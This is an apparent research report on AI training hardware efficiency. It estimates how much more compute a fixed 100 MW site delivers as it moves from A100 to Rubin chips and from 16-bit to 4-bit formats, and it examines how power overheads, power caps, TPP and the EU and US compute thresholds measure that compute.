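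The utilization of large BF16 runs on Hopper chips seems to fall within the 20% to 60% that the Joint Research Centre considers typical. At their peak rate, Meta's 16,384 H100s would have finished training Llama 3.1 405B in 27 days. If the run took the usual two to four months, its utilization was between 23% and 45%.

DeepSeek's FP8 run used a smaller share of the peak. The company reported using about 2.7 million H800 hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. This is 17% of the H800's FP8 peak, or 34% of its BF16 peak.

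NVIDIA reports that software improvements sped up DeepSeek-V3 training on Blackwell GB300 chips from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip in three months. NVIDIA doesn't state the number format, but if it was mainly FP8, utilization rose from 26% to 33%. By the standard formula, the reported speed of 6,338 tokens per second per chip gives 1,407 trillion FLOP/s, or 28% of the FP8 peak. NVIDIA's count is higher probably because it includes attention arithmetic that the formula leaves out.

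The two DeepSeek figures aren't directly comparable because the Hopper figure is an average over a full training run, while NVIDIA's shows what its latest software can do. Neither includes a power measurement.

### Speed per chip and speed per watt

NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead over the GB200 to more memory and a larger power budget. The GB300 was 4.2 times as fast as the H100 in the 405B benchmark, but its rated power is 1,400 W, the top of the range for its generation and twice that of the H100. The gain per rated watt is therefore about 2.1 times, including the effect of switching from FP8 to FP4.

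*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested B200s and B300s in BF16 and found that the B300's advantage was larger when it drew more of its 1,100 W limit. The benchmarking company KRAI saw a similar effect between two types of Hopper chip. In its MLPerf tests, GH200s drew about 510 W each and took 30–35% longer than H200s drawing about 700 W. Multiplying power by time gives about the same energy for the job on both chips, or slightly less on the GH200s.

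MLPerf has an optional power test, but hardly anyone uses it. Genkina reports in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that only Lenovo submitted power measurements in version 5.0, and that fine-tuning a model on two Blackwell GPUs took 6.11 gigajoules. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because two chips drawing 1,400 W each would need 25 days to use that much energy, and entrants normally complete the task in half an hour or less.

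The best energy comparison between formats comes from inference. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) compared 28 pairs of models that differed only in format. On average, the FP8 versions used 27% less GPU energy than the BF16 ones. On a server with eight H100s they used 21% less, which means about 1.27 times as much work per joule. Training may differ, since inference often spends more of its time waiting for memory.

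### The gain that remains

**From BF16 to FP8, the delivered gain is probably between 1.2 and 1.6 times** on chips whose FP8 peak is twice their BF16 peak. FP8 clearly speeds up training, but the size of the gain is inferred, because none of these tests times the same training run in both formats. The speedups in *Quartet II* imply that 43% to 54% of the time in a BF16 step is spent on work that a shorter format speeds up. Amdahl's law then gives a gain of 1.27 to 1.37 times for FP8, and the token overhead, which DeepSeek's trials put below 8%, could lower this to about 1.2. If matrix products take 75% of a much larger model's step time, the gain would be 1.6 times. Rubin could gain more, since its FP8 peak is over four times its BF16 peak.

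**The measured gain from FP8 to FP4 is 1.1 to 1.4 times.** The lower end is fairly firm for models of about 8 billion parameters, because the gain was 1.09 to 1.15 times in tests on both AMD's and NVIDIA's chips. The upper end depends on NVIDIA's results for one large model and includes software improvements. These figures all come from short benchmark runs. Over trillions of tokens, the overhead could cancel the gain or make FP4 slower than FP8, unless developers switch back to a higher-precision format before the run ends.

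## From the chip's rated power to the electricity meter

Those speed gains are for individual chips, but a site's electricity meter also measures the power used by everything that keeps the chips running. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but a site needs about 1,560 W for each one. In newer systems, a larger share of the power reaches the chip. Operators can also run chips below their rated power, which usually gives more operations per joule.

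### Where the watts go

Power reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, batteries cover short outages, and power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. Regulators next to each chip bring that down to roughly 1 volt. Every conversion turns some energy into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove the heat use more energy.

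Inside a server, the accelerators share the power supply with host processors, host memory, network cards and usually fans. An accelerator's rated power already includes the high-bandwidth memory in its package. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) measured memory power of about 125 W on an H100 and 220 W on an H200 in a test that kept the memory busy.

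Pilz and colleagues estimate a site's peak power with a simple formula:

facility power = number of chips × rated power × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the server, the network switches and storage. With a PUE of 1.10, the formula gives 1,560 W per H100, or 313 MW for the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus. Pilz and colleagues report 300 MW for that site, so their figure is probably an estimate from this formula, not a meter reading. Epoch AI's estimate of 22 MW for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about 1,340 W per H100.

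The H100 server itself accounts for most of the 2.03. *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, a set of exam notes, puts NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX H100 at about 10.2 kW. (The notes attribute all of that to the GPUs, but eight of them at 700 W use only 5.6 kW.) That is 1.82 times the power of the GPUs alone, and the gap between 1.82 and 2.03 presumably covers equipment outside the server. On these figures, a 100 MW site divides its power roughly as follows:

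| Use | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Cooling and power conversion outside the racks | 9 |
| Switches and storage outside the servers | 9 |
| Host processors, memory, fans and other server parts | 37 |
| 64,000 H100s | 45 |

Less than half of the site's power reaches the accelerators. The next table compares newer systems, with all figures in watts per accelerator.

| System | Accelerator | Server or rack | Whole facility |
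|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 700 | 1,275 | 1,560 |
| DGX B300 server | 1,100 | 1,810 | 2,200* |
| GB200 rack | up to 1,200 | 1,740–1,880 | 2,100–2,300* |
| Vera Rubin rack, full power | 2,300 | 3,150 | 3,500–4,300 |

\* These figures assume the same ratio of facility power to server power as for the H100.

The B300 server figure, a rating of 14.5 kW for eight GPUs, comes from M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025). *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* lists a limit of 1,100 W for the B300 in such servers, well below the 1,400 W at the top of the Blackwell range.

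A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists its operating power as 125–135 kW. According to Sun, who compiles chip specifications from the trade press, two GPUs and their host processor can together draw up to 2,700 W. At that draw, the rack's 36 sets would use 97 kW, leaving 28–38 kW for switches, network cards and conversion losses.

At first, the only public power figures for Rubin racks came from one analyst. Spheron, a cloud company, traces them to Ming-Chi Kuo, who estimated 190 kW at the efficient setting and 230 kW at the fast one. NVIDIA now gives 227 kW for the fast setting, which supports Kuo's estimate for that setting.

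The overhead has shrunk with each design. A server or rack needs 1.82 times the power of its accelerators with the H100, about 1.65 times with the B300, 1.5 with the GB200 and 1.37 with Rubin. This is partly because the accelerators draw much more power, so the other parts account for a smaller share of the total. Designers have also removed some of those parts. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* describes how the GB200 rack connects its GPUs with about two miles of copper cable. Optical links would need powered transceivers at both ends.

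### Cooling, and the little that is left to gain

Liquid removes heat from a chip more effectively than air does, so it can cool the chip even when the liquid itself is fairly warm. Rubin racks accept coolant at 45°C. Outside air is usually cooler than that, so a site can often release the heat through simple radiators without running chillers. NVIDIA says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

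Pilz and colleagues assume that the PUE of AI data centers fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.22 in 2019 and 1.10 in 2025. These are rough values. A US energy report put specialized AI sites at 1.14 in 2023, which was 0.29 below the average of 1.43 for all data centers, and Pilz and colleagues subtracted the same amount from the overall average for each of the other years.

For a given facility power, compute is inversely proportional to PUE. Moving from 1.43 to 1.14 therefore provides 25% more compute from the same grid connection. The improvement from 2019 to 2025 was worth 11% in total, or less than 2% a year. A site at 1.10 could gain at most another 10%, even if cooling and power conversion used no power. Hardware improving at the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for whole systems provides the same 10% in about four months.

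PUE also misses some of the benefit of liquid cooling, because the fans inside a server count as computing equipment. Suppose a server draws 1,000 W, of which its fans use 100 W, and the building needs another 150 W to cool it. The PUE is 1.15. If liquid cooling removes the fans and nothing else changes, the total falls from 1,150 W to 1,050 W, but the PUE rises to 1.17. An analyst who compares sites by PUE alone would rank the liquid-cooled site as less efficient, even though it uses less power for the same computing.

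### Why slower chips use less energy

A chip's switching power is the energy per switch (capacitance times voltage squared) multiplied by the clock speed f:

P ≈ C × V² × f

A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, because transistors switch more quickly at higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, switching power grows with the cube of the speed and energy per operation grows with its square, so the last few percent of speed require the most extra power.

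Some of a chip's power doesn't depend on the clock. Transistors leak current even when they are idle, and in Ujeniya and colleagues' tests the memory ran at the same frequency under every power limit. Take an invented 700 W chip that spends 500 W on switching and 200 W on everything else:

| Clock speed | Power (W) | Energy per operation, relative to full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 1.00 |
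| 80% | 456 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 308 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 232 | 0.83 |

At 80% speed the chip uses 35% less power, so a site could run more chips and do more work with the same electricity. Below about 60% speed, the fixed 200 W is spread over so few operations that energy per operation rises as the chip slows further. Real chips also have a minimum voltage, and once they reach it, slowing the clock further saves no switching energy per operation.

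### What power-capping tests found

Operators usually set a power cap and let the chip adjust its clock and voltage. Ujeniya and colleagues capped 16 H100s and 16 H200s at levels from 200 to 700 W and timed large matrix multiplications, repeating each test 50 times on every chip. Between 500 and 700 W, each extra 100 W added only about 10% to the speed. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 W therefore reduces power by 29% and speed by about 17%, so each operation takes 14% less energy.

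Tighter power caps generally raised efficiency further, except at 200 W on the H200, where memory used so much of the allowed power that the processor had to slow down drastically. These tests used 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need, so the exact trade-off in 16 or 8 bits may differ.

The tests also left out the rest of the server. If the other parts of a DGX H100 keep drawing 575 W per GPU, capping the GPU at 500 W cuts the total from 1,275 W to 1,075 W, or 16%. That is slightly less than the 17% loss of speed, so the site gets no more compute per megawatt. This case is pessimistic because servers rarely draw their full rated power, but several tests confirm that the other parts don't slow down with the GPU. *Benchmark-based Study of CPU/GPU Power-Related Features through JAX and TensorFlow* (2025) found that capping an A100 barely changed the power of its host processor.

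NVIDIA's own efficiency settings do better because they also turn down parts the job doesn't need. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025) of NVIDIA describe a setting called Max-Q that adjusts the clock, memory and links between GPUs together. They measured the power of complete B200 servers while training four models. The speed loss in the last column follows from their power and energy figures.

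| Model | GPU power saved | Server power saved | Energy saved | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 type, 5 billion parameters | 4% | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Nemotron, 22 billion | 18% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| BERT Large | 16% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

A site limited by power could use these savings to run 9% to 14% more servers and get 6% to 11% more training compute from the same electricity.

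Lowering only the clock on the B200 reduced speed by 10% and power by 5%, so each job used about 6% more energy. Narayanaswamy and colleagues explain that the B200 already runs at an efficient combination of clock and voltage at its 1,000 W rating, and that the rest of the system draws the same power when the clock is lowered.

The H100 had more room for improvement. With no limit on how much speed could drop, Max-Q cut power by 18% to 36% and speed by 3% to 16% across a mix of AI and scientific programs, raising performance per watt by 12% to 32%. It isn't clear whether these figures cover only the GPUs or the whole server, which matters a great deal given the H100 server's overhead.

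### What limits running more chips more slowly

Capping a GPU's power too low can waste a lot of energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested caps on Blackwell GPUs that drew about 420 W each while answering one request at a time. A 400 W cap did not slow them, but a 300 W cap cut their speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the energy per token to 2.5 times its level at 400 W. When the same GPUs handled several requests a second, the 300 W cap was slightly more efficient than the 400 W one. Operators therefore have to find the best cap for each workload. These were inference tests, and a large training run would probably behave differently.

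Running chips more slowly also raises the hardware cost of a given amount of compute. The hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of $11.7 million per megawatt for the data center itself, which comes to about $18,000 per H100. An owner who slows the chips to save power is saving on the data center, which costs less than the chips, so doing this makes sense mainly when the grid can't supply any more power.

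Communication between chips reduces the gain, because speed doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. CoreWeave got 2.7 times the speed from four times as many chips. If the same scaling held for small increases, the 14% more servers in the best B200 case would give 7% more compute instead of 11%. The true loss may be smaller, because slower chips spend less of their time waiting for the network.

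### Capacity, peak draw and average draw

A site's megawatts can mean its contracted capacity, which is what the utility has agreed to supply; its peak draw, which is the most power it takes; or its average draw, which is the energy it uses over a period divided by the length of that period. It is often unclear which of these a published figure refers to. Pilz and colleagues found reported power for only 15% of the systems they studied, and some of those reports may leave out cooling and conversion losses.

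Equipment ratings can be even further from the actual draw. Supermicro's GB200 rack has eight power shelves of 33 kW each, 264 kW in all, but its data sheet lists only 132 kW, presumably because the other half is a reserve. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was on average 1.5 times the average power during a benchmark, across the systems for which they had both figures.

The draw also depends on what the chip is doing. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* measured B200s at 93% of their rated power while training ViT-Large, an image model built from a few large matrix products, and at 58% while training ResNet-50, which consists of many small operations. Ujeniya and colleagues also saw the draw differ by up to 100 W between random and constant numbers, because random numbers make more transistors switch.

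A meter can also record power that isn't used for computing. NVIDIA's GB300 systems include a "burner" that keeps the GPUs drawing power when their work pauses, so that demand on the grid doesn't drop suddenly. If the pause continues, the burner lowers the draw gradually. The burner and the energy storage in the racks may together blur the patterns that Kimpson and colleagues used to recognize training from a site's power readings.

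Confusing the three kinds of megawatts can distort an estimate considerably. Suppose a site has a contract for 100 MW and enough H100s to draw 80 MW at full load, but draws only 60 MW on average because of stoppages. It trains in 16-bit precision for 100 days and achieves 40% of the peak rate, including the stoppages.

| Figure the analyst uses | Watts per chip | Implied chips | Estimated training compute | Error |
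|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak draw, 80 MW | 1,560 | 51,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | none |
| Contracted capacity, 100 MW | 1,560 | 64,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 25% too high |
| Average draw, 60 MW | 1,560 | 38,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 25% too low |
| Contracted capacity, 100 MW | 700 | 143,000 | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 times too high |

Using the average gives too low an answer because it deducts the stoppages twice. The worst mistake, shown in the last row, is dividing the site's power by the bare chip's rated power.

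Some Rubin sites will have more chips than they can run at full power. NVIDIA's 100 MW design allows 2,500 W for each of its 40,000 GPUs, but a rack at the fast setting needs 3,150 W per GPU before any site-level cooling. The design works because NVIDIA's MaxLPS software moves power between racks as demand changes, which NVIDIA says makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. Without that 40%, the site would hold about 28,600 GPUs at 3,500 W each. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows still more power per GPU, with 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, or about 4,300 W each. At that rate, 100 MW would support about 23,000 GPUs.

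NVIDIA acknowledges that training leaves less spare power to share than inference does, because all the chips in a training run work hard at the same time. The 40,000 GPUs could train together only at reduced power, so they wouldn't reach their combined peak rate. With 28,600 GPUs at full power, the site's 16-bit peak is 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule instead of 1.6 × 10^12. That is 1.7 times the figure for Colossus instead of 2.4 times, or 1.4 times with Supermicro's allowance.

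Counting the racks at such a site would overstate its training compute, but its cooling is a better guide. NVIDIA advises builders to give each rack enough wiring and cooling for full power, but to size the main water loop only for the efficient setting. The cooling equipment that Epoch AI counts in satellite images therefore limits how much power the site can use for weeks at a time.

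## Units for comparing unlike chips and formats

A site's compute is ambiguous even when its exact chip count is known, because a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each count as one FLOP. NVIDIA's B300 has a dense peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. Depending on the unit, one B300 counts as 2.5 to almost 8 H100s. Which unit is better depends on whether the comparison is between hardware or the training runs that use it.

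### Raw FLOP/s in a stated format

The simplest approach is to compare chips in a single format. In BF16, the B300's rate is 2.5 times the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s. Manufacturers publish these rates, which are inputs to the formula for training compute when the run uses the same format.

A chip's speed in one format doesn't show how fast it is in the others. If a rule capped the BF16 rate, a chip designer could keep the 16-bit circuits slow and speed up the shorter formats, much as NVIDIA did with Rubin for commercial reasons. A cap on the FP4 rate would miss the H100 and every other chip without FP4 circuits.

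Peak rates and the units derived from them also leave out memory and interconnect (the links between chips). Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference, or running models that work through long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A designer under a cap on peak rates could still get more useful work out of the same peak by adding faster memory and better links.

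### TPP and bit-operations

US export controls multiply a chip's operation rate by the length of the numbers. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add pairs, in trillions per second. Each pair is two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the dense FLOP/s figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. For an H100 in BF16, the calculation is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

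TPP stays the same if halving the bit length doubles the rate, and rises by half if it triples the rate. The table applies the formula to the dense peak rates given earlier for each format.

| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 35,200 | 35,200 | 35,200 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

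The small difference for the H100 comes only from rounding. TPP can also fall at lower precision. Blackwell chips run 6-bit formats no faster than 8-bit ones, so a B200's TPP is only 26,400 in 6-bit formats.

The US rule uses a chip's highest TPP value, so a B300 counts as 60,000 even if its owner never uses FP4. Rubin may count as more than 140,000, because the rule is based on the highest rate the manufacturer claims. NVIDIA claims 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for FP4 inference. If that figure is for dense arithmetic, the only kind the rule counts, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000.

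TPP can also measure quantity. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the US regulations from August 2026, exporters applying for a license to ship AI chips must calculate their total TPP. A shipment of 1,000 B300s would total 60 million TPP.

Epoch AI uses the same measure without the factor of a trillion and calls it bit-operations per second. An H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025.

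The choice of format can change the ranking in such comparisons. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB200 at 1.76 times. It doesn't say which format it used for chips whose TPP varies by format. If it used the highest value, as the US rule does, then a third of the GB300's score is available only in FP4. For a buyer who trains in FP8, the GB300 would drop to 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the older GB200 would be the better value.

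TPP is a reasonable measure of how much arithmetic hardware a chip contains. If halving the width of a matrix unit's numbers roughly halves its area, as in Chen and colleagues' model, two chips with the same TPP have roughly similar amounts of arithmetic circuitry, whichever formats they are designed for.

TPP is a worse measure of how useful the chip is for training, because it assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth exactly a quarter of a 16-bit one. The US rule gives the example of a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The same TPP corresponds to 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A designer who had to stay under that limit could therefore leave out fast 16-bit and 8-bit circuits and build a chip with a very high FP4 rate.

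So far the designer would gain little from this. AMD's chips also have twice the peak rate in FP4 as in FP8, but that made training only 9–10% faster in Cim and colleagues' tests. A chip without fast 16-bit circuits would do even worse, since 4-bit recipes keep some layers in BF16. The gain would grow if developers learned to train every layer in 4 bits. Sparsity is another possible loophole, because sparse rates don't count towards TPP, but developers have mostly ignored it.

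### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is easier to picture than a TPP of 15,832. To calculate it, an analyst divides the performance of a chip or a site by the performance of one H100. The result depends on which performance figures go into the division:

| What the analyst compares | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 rates | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| FP8 rates | 2.2 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Highest TPP | 2.2 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
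| Fastest formats (FP4 against the H100's FP8) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 17.7 |

A site with 100,000 B300s therefore has about 253,000 H100-equivalents in BF16, or 758,000 if both chips use their fastest formats. Using the ratio of the B300's FP4 rate to the H100's BF16 rate would give 1.5 million, but that counts the speedup from a shorter format only for the B300.

Measured performance falls between the extremes. In NVIDIA's benchmark results for Llama 3.1 405B, a GB300 training in NVFP4 was 4.2 times as fast as an H100 training in FP8. The B300's TPP ratio of 3.8 is closest to this, partly by coincidence. TPP counts FP4 at less than its peak rate, and the real speedup from FP4 also falls well short of the peak, but for unrelated reasons. Software improvements also contributed to the measured speedup.

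The choice of format also affects estimates of how fast efficiency is improving. From the H100 to Rubin at its 1,800 W setting, efficiency rose 12% a year in BF16 and 36% a year in FP8. When each chip was rated in its fastest format, H100-equivalents per watt rose by a factor of 6.9, or 62% a year.

Analysts sometimes convert megawatts directly into H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. But a site with H100s needs about 1,560 W per chip, so 10 MW would support only about 6,400. At 3,500 W per chip, 10 MW would power about 2,900 Rubin chips, equivalent to roughly 12,000 H100s in BF16 or 51,000 in the fastest formats.

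Anyone who reports H100-equivalents should state the number format. Otherwise, a company could use FP4 to impress investors and BF16 to stay below a regulatory limit, and both figures would be correct. A chip designer could help the company stay below the limit by holding down the chip's processing rate in whichever format the regulator uses.

### Performance density

Buyers can get around a cap on the TPP of each chip by using more chips. Suppose the cap is 5,000 and a designer has a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters. The designer could sell it as two chips, each with half the TPP and half the area. Both would be legal, and together they would do nearly the same work.

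Performance density is TPP divided by chip area, so it doesn't change when a designer splits a chip in half. The original chip has a density of 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10, and each half has a density of 4,000 ÷ 400 = 10. The area includes all logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern chips. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a density limit to prevent future workarounds and stopped using interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict.

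Adding area that does no arithmetic lowers a chip's density. If one of the half-size chips gained another 400 square millimeters of on-chip memory, its density would fall from 10 to 5. The extra memory would raise the manufacturing cost but save energy on fetching data, so the chip would work better despite its lower density.

A lower clock speed has a similar effect. The hypothetical 700 W chip from the discussion of power caps used 27% less energy per operation at 60% of its full speed. If it were sold with that lower speed as its maximum, its TPP and performance density would fall by 40%, but a site with a limited power supply could do about 1.4 times as much work per joule. Performance density is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a megawatt can support. It is better for judging how advanced a chip is and how much silicon a buyer would need to match a better one.

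### Training FLOP adjusted for quality

The units so far describe chips. To compare training runs in different formats, one can instead ask how much higher-precision training would have produced an equally good model:

adjusted FLOP = training FLOP ÷ (1 + token overhead)

The standard formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4. The run was equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP of 8-bit training, given the token overhead of about 60% estimated earlier. It would be equivalent to 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP with the 17% overhead of the version that finished its forward pass in BF16.

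Counting bits would have given a lower figure than either, 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP (ignoring the layers in BF16), because it treats a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one. That would be right only if the token overhead were 100%, and none of the overheads estimated earlier from published loss gaps is that high. Kumar and colleagues' scaling law does imply a penalty that large, since it requires about 2.5 times as many parameters at 4 bits as at 8, but they fitted it to rounding methods that researchers have since improved on. So a raw FLOP count somewhat overstates what low-precision training achieves, but a bit-weighted count probably understates it by more.

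Adjusted FLOP is the best of these measures in principle, but it is hard to calculate. Measuring the overhead properly means training the model again at higher precision, and a figure borrowed from another model may be wrong. Chip designers would find the measure hard to exploit, because better rounding circuits would raise the adjusted count along with the quality of the model, but developers could easily exploit it by overstating the overhead.

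### How the rules count different precisions

The EU's AI Act can classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", so an FP4 operation counts as much toward the threshold as a BF16 one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026 but mentions no change on this point.

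The US has used both approaches. Its controls on chips weight each operation by its number of bits, but a 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set reporting thresholds for training runs as plain counts of operations.

If operations count equally in every format, the same threshold takes much less hardware to reach in a short format. At its peak rate, a single B300 would need 1.1 million hours to perform 10^25 operations in BF16 and 185,000 hours in FP4. The real difference is smaller because FP4 runs speed up by much less than sixfold, but a site can still reach the threshold sooner and with less electricity by using a shorter format.

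For a developer who wants to stay below the threshold, low precision is a slight disadvantage. Suppose a model would take 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train in FP8. If FP4 needs 17% more tokens to reach the same quality, the count rises to 1.05 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold.

A bit-weighted threshold would create a much larger distortion. If the limit were equivalent to 10^25 operations in BF16, a developer could perform 4 × 10^25 in FP4. Even if FP4 required 60% more tokens than FP8 to reach the same quality, that run would produce as good a model as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in FP8. The limit would become looser each time developers moved to a shorter format, so the Commission's equal count is the better choice for training runs.

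The Commission lets developers calculate training compute either from the model and its data, which doesn't involve precision, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak rate and the utilization. The hardware method gives the wrong count if the developer uses the peak rate for a different format from the one the run used. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the count is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That rate is the H100's 16-bit peak, so if the run had used FP8 and reached half of the FP8 peak, the true count would be twice as high.

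An error of that size would violate the Commission's requirement that estimates be accurate to within 30%. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest comparing results from different methods as one way to verify a declared run. Such a comparison should expose this kind of mistake, because the wrong peak rate would change only the hardware-based figure.

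The Commission's annex may leave a gap for integer arithmetic, because it mentions only floating-point precision. TPP counts integer and floating-point operations in the same way, and the US executive order covered both. A developer that trained in 8-bit integers, which Chen and colleagues found to use less energy than FP8, might argue that its operations were not FLOP. The argument would be weak, since the annex also tells developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

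## What a fixed power envelope can hold as its chips are replaced

If a 100 MW site replaced its A100s with Rubin chips and moved from 16-bit to 4-bit training, it could do about five to nine times as much training on the same electricity. Its peak computing rate would rise nearly 30-fold, but much of that increase would not carry over to actual training. An outside observer could miss the change because the building and the power bill could stay the same.

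### Filling 100 MW with different chips

The table below shows the site filled with one type of chip at a time and training at full load for 90 days. The number of chips depends on the facility power each one needs. An H100 needs 1,560 W, a B300 in an eight-GPU server about 2,200 W, and a Rubin at full power 3,500 W. The formula that Pilz and colleagues use gives about 890 W for an A100.

| Chip and format | Chips installed | Peak FLOP/s | Delivered FLOP/s | Training FLOP in 90 days |
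|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 112,000 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| H100, BF16 | 64,000 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, FP8 | 64,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.3–4.1 × 10^19 | 2.6–3.2 × 10^26 |
| B300, FP8 | 45,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 5.3–6.5 × 10^19 | 4.1–5.1 × 10^26 |
| B300, FP4 | 45,000 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 6.4–9.2 × 10^19 | 5.0–7.1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 28,600 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 6.7–12.8 × 10^19 | 5.2–10 × 10^26 |

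The delivered figures assume that a BF16 run achieves 40% of peak on every chip. FP8 then multiplies throughput by 1.3 in the low case and 1.6 in the high case, and FP4 multiplies it by a further 1.2 or 1.4. These factors leave out the extra tokens that low-precision training needs, which could cancel the gain from FP4.

The B300 has slightly lower peak rates in this server than in a GB300 rack. NVIDIA gives the eight-GPU server a dense FP4 peak of 108,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 13,500 trillion per chip. Its figure for the 72-GPU rack works out to 15,000 trillion per chip. The reseller Exxact lists B200 and B300 servers with the same maximum power and the same 8-bit and 16-bit rates. A site with B200s would therefore match the table's FP8 row, but its FP4 peak would be a third lower.

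The Rubin row is the least certain because it rests on a forecast. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) predicts that a Rubin rack will be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 rack on most workloads, depending on whether arithmetic or communication is the bottleneck. The table uses those two values, which are plausible because Rubin's FP4 peak is 2.3 times the GB300's and its links to other chips are twice as fast.

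But each Rubin also needs about 1.6 times as much power as a B300. In the low case, the Rubin site does only 5% more training than the B300 site. If each Rubin needed 4,300 W, as Supermicro's design allows, the Rubin site would do less.

NVIDIA is more optimistic, claiming a 3.5-fold speedup for FP4 training, probably over the older GB200. That would put even the low case for Rubin above 10^27 FLOP. NVIDIA also projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Since each Rubin GPU draws more power, that would be about 2.5 times as much training per watt.

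Published training speeds offer a rough check on the FP8 rows. The same assumptions give 1,300 to 1,600 trillion FLOP/s for a GB300, and NVIDIA reported 1,298 to 1,648 trillion when training DeepSeek-V3. The H100 row may be too high, because the site would deliver only 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the average speed of DeepSeek's own run on H800s.

Delivered FLOP/s in the FP4 rows is only 7% to 15% of peak. Applying the usual 40% utilization to Rubin's FP4 peak would give 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, three to six times the figure in the table.

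### How much comes from the chip and how much from the format

To separate the two, compare each site with the A100 site in BF16 first, then switch to the shorter format. The two gains multiply.

| Replacement for A100s in BF16 | Gain from newer hardware, still in BF16 | Gain from shorter format, at peak | Gain from shorter format, delivered | Total delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in FP8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3–1.6 | 2.4–2.9 |
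| B300 in FP4 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.6–2.2 | 4.6–6.6 |
| Rubin in FP4 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 1.5–2.8 | 4.8–9.2 |

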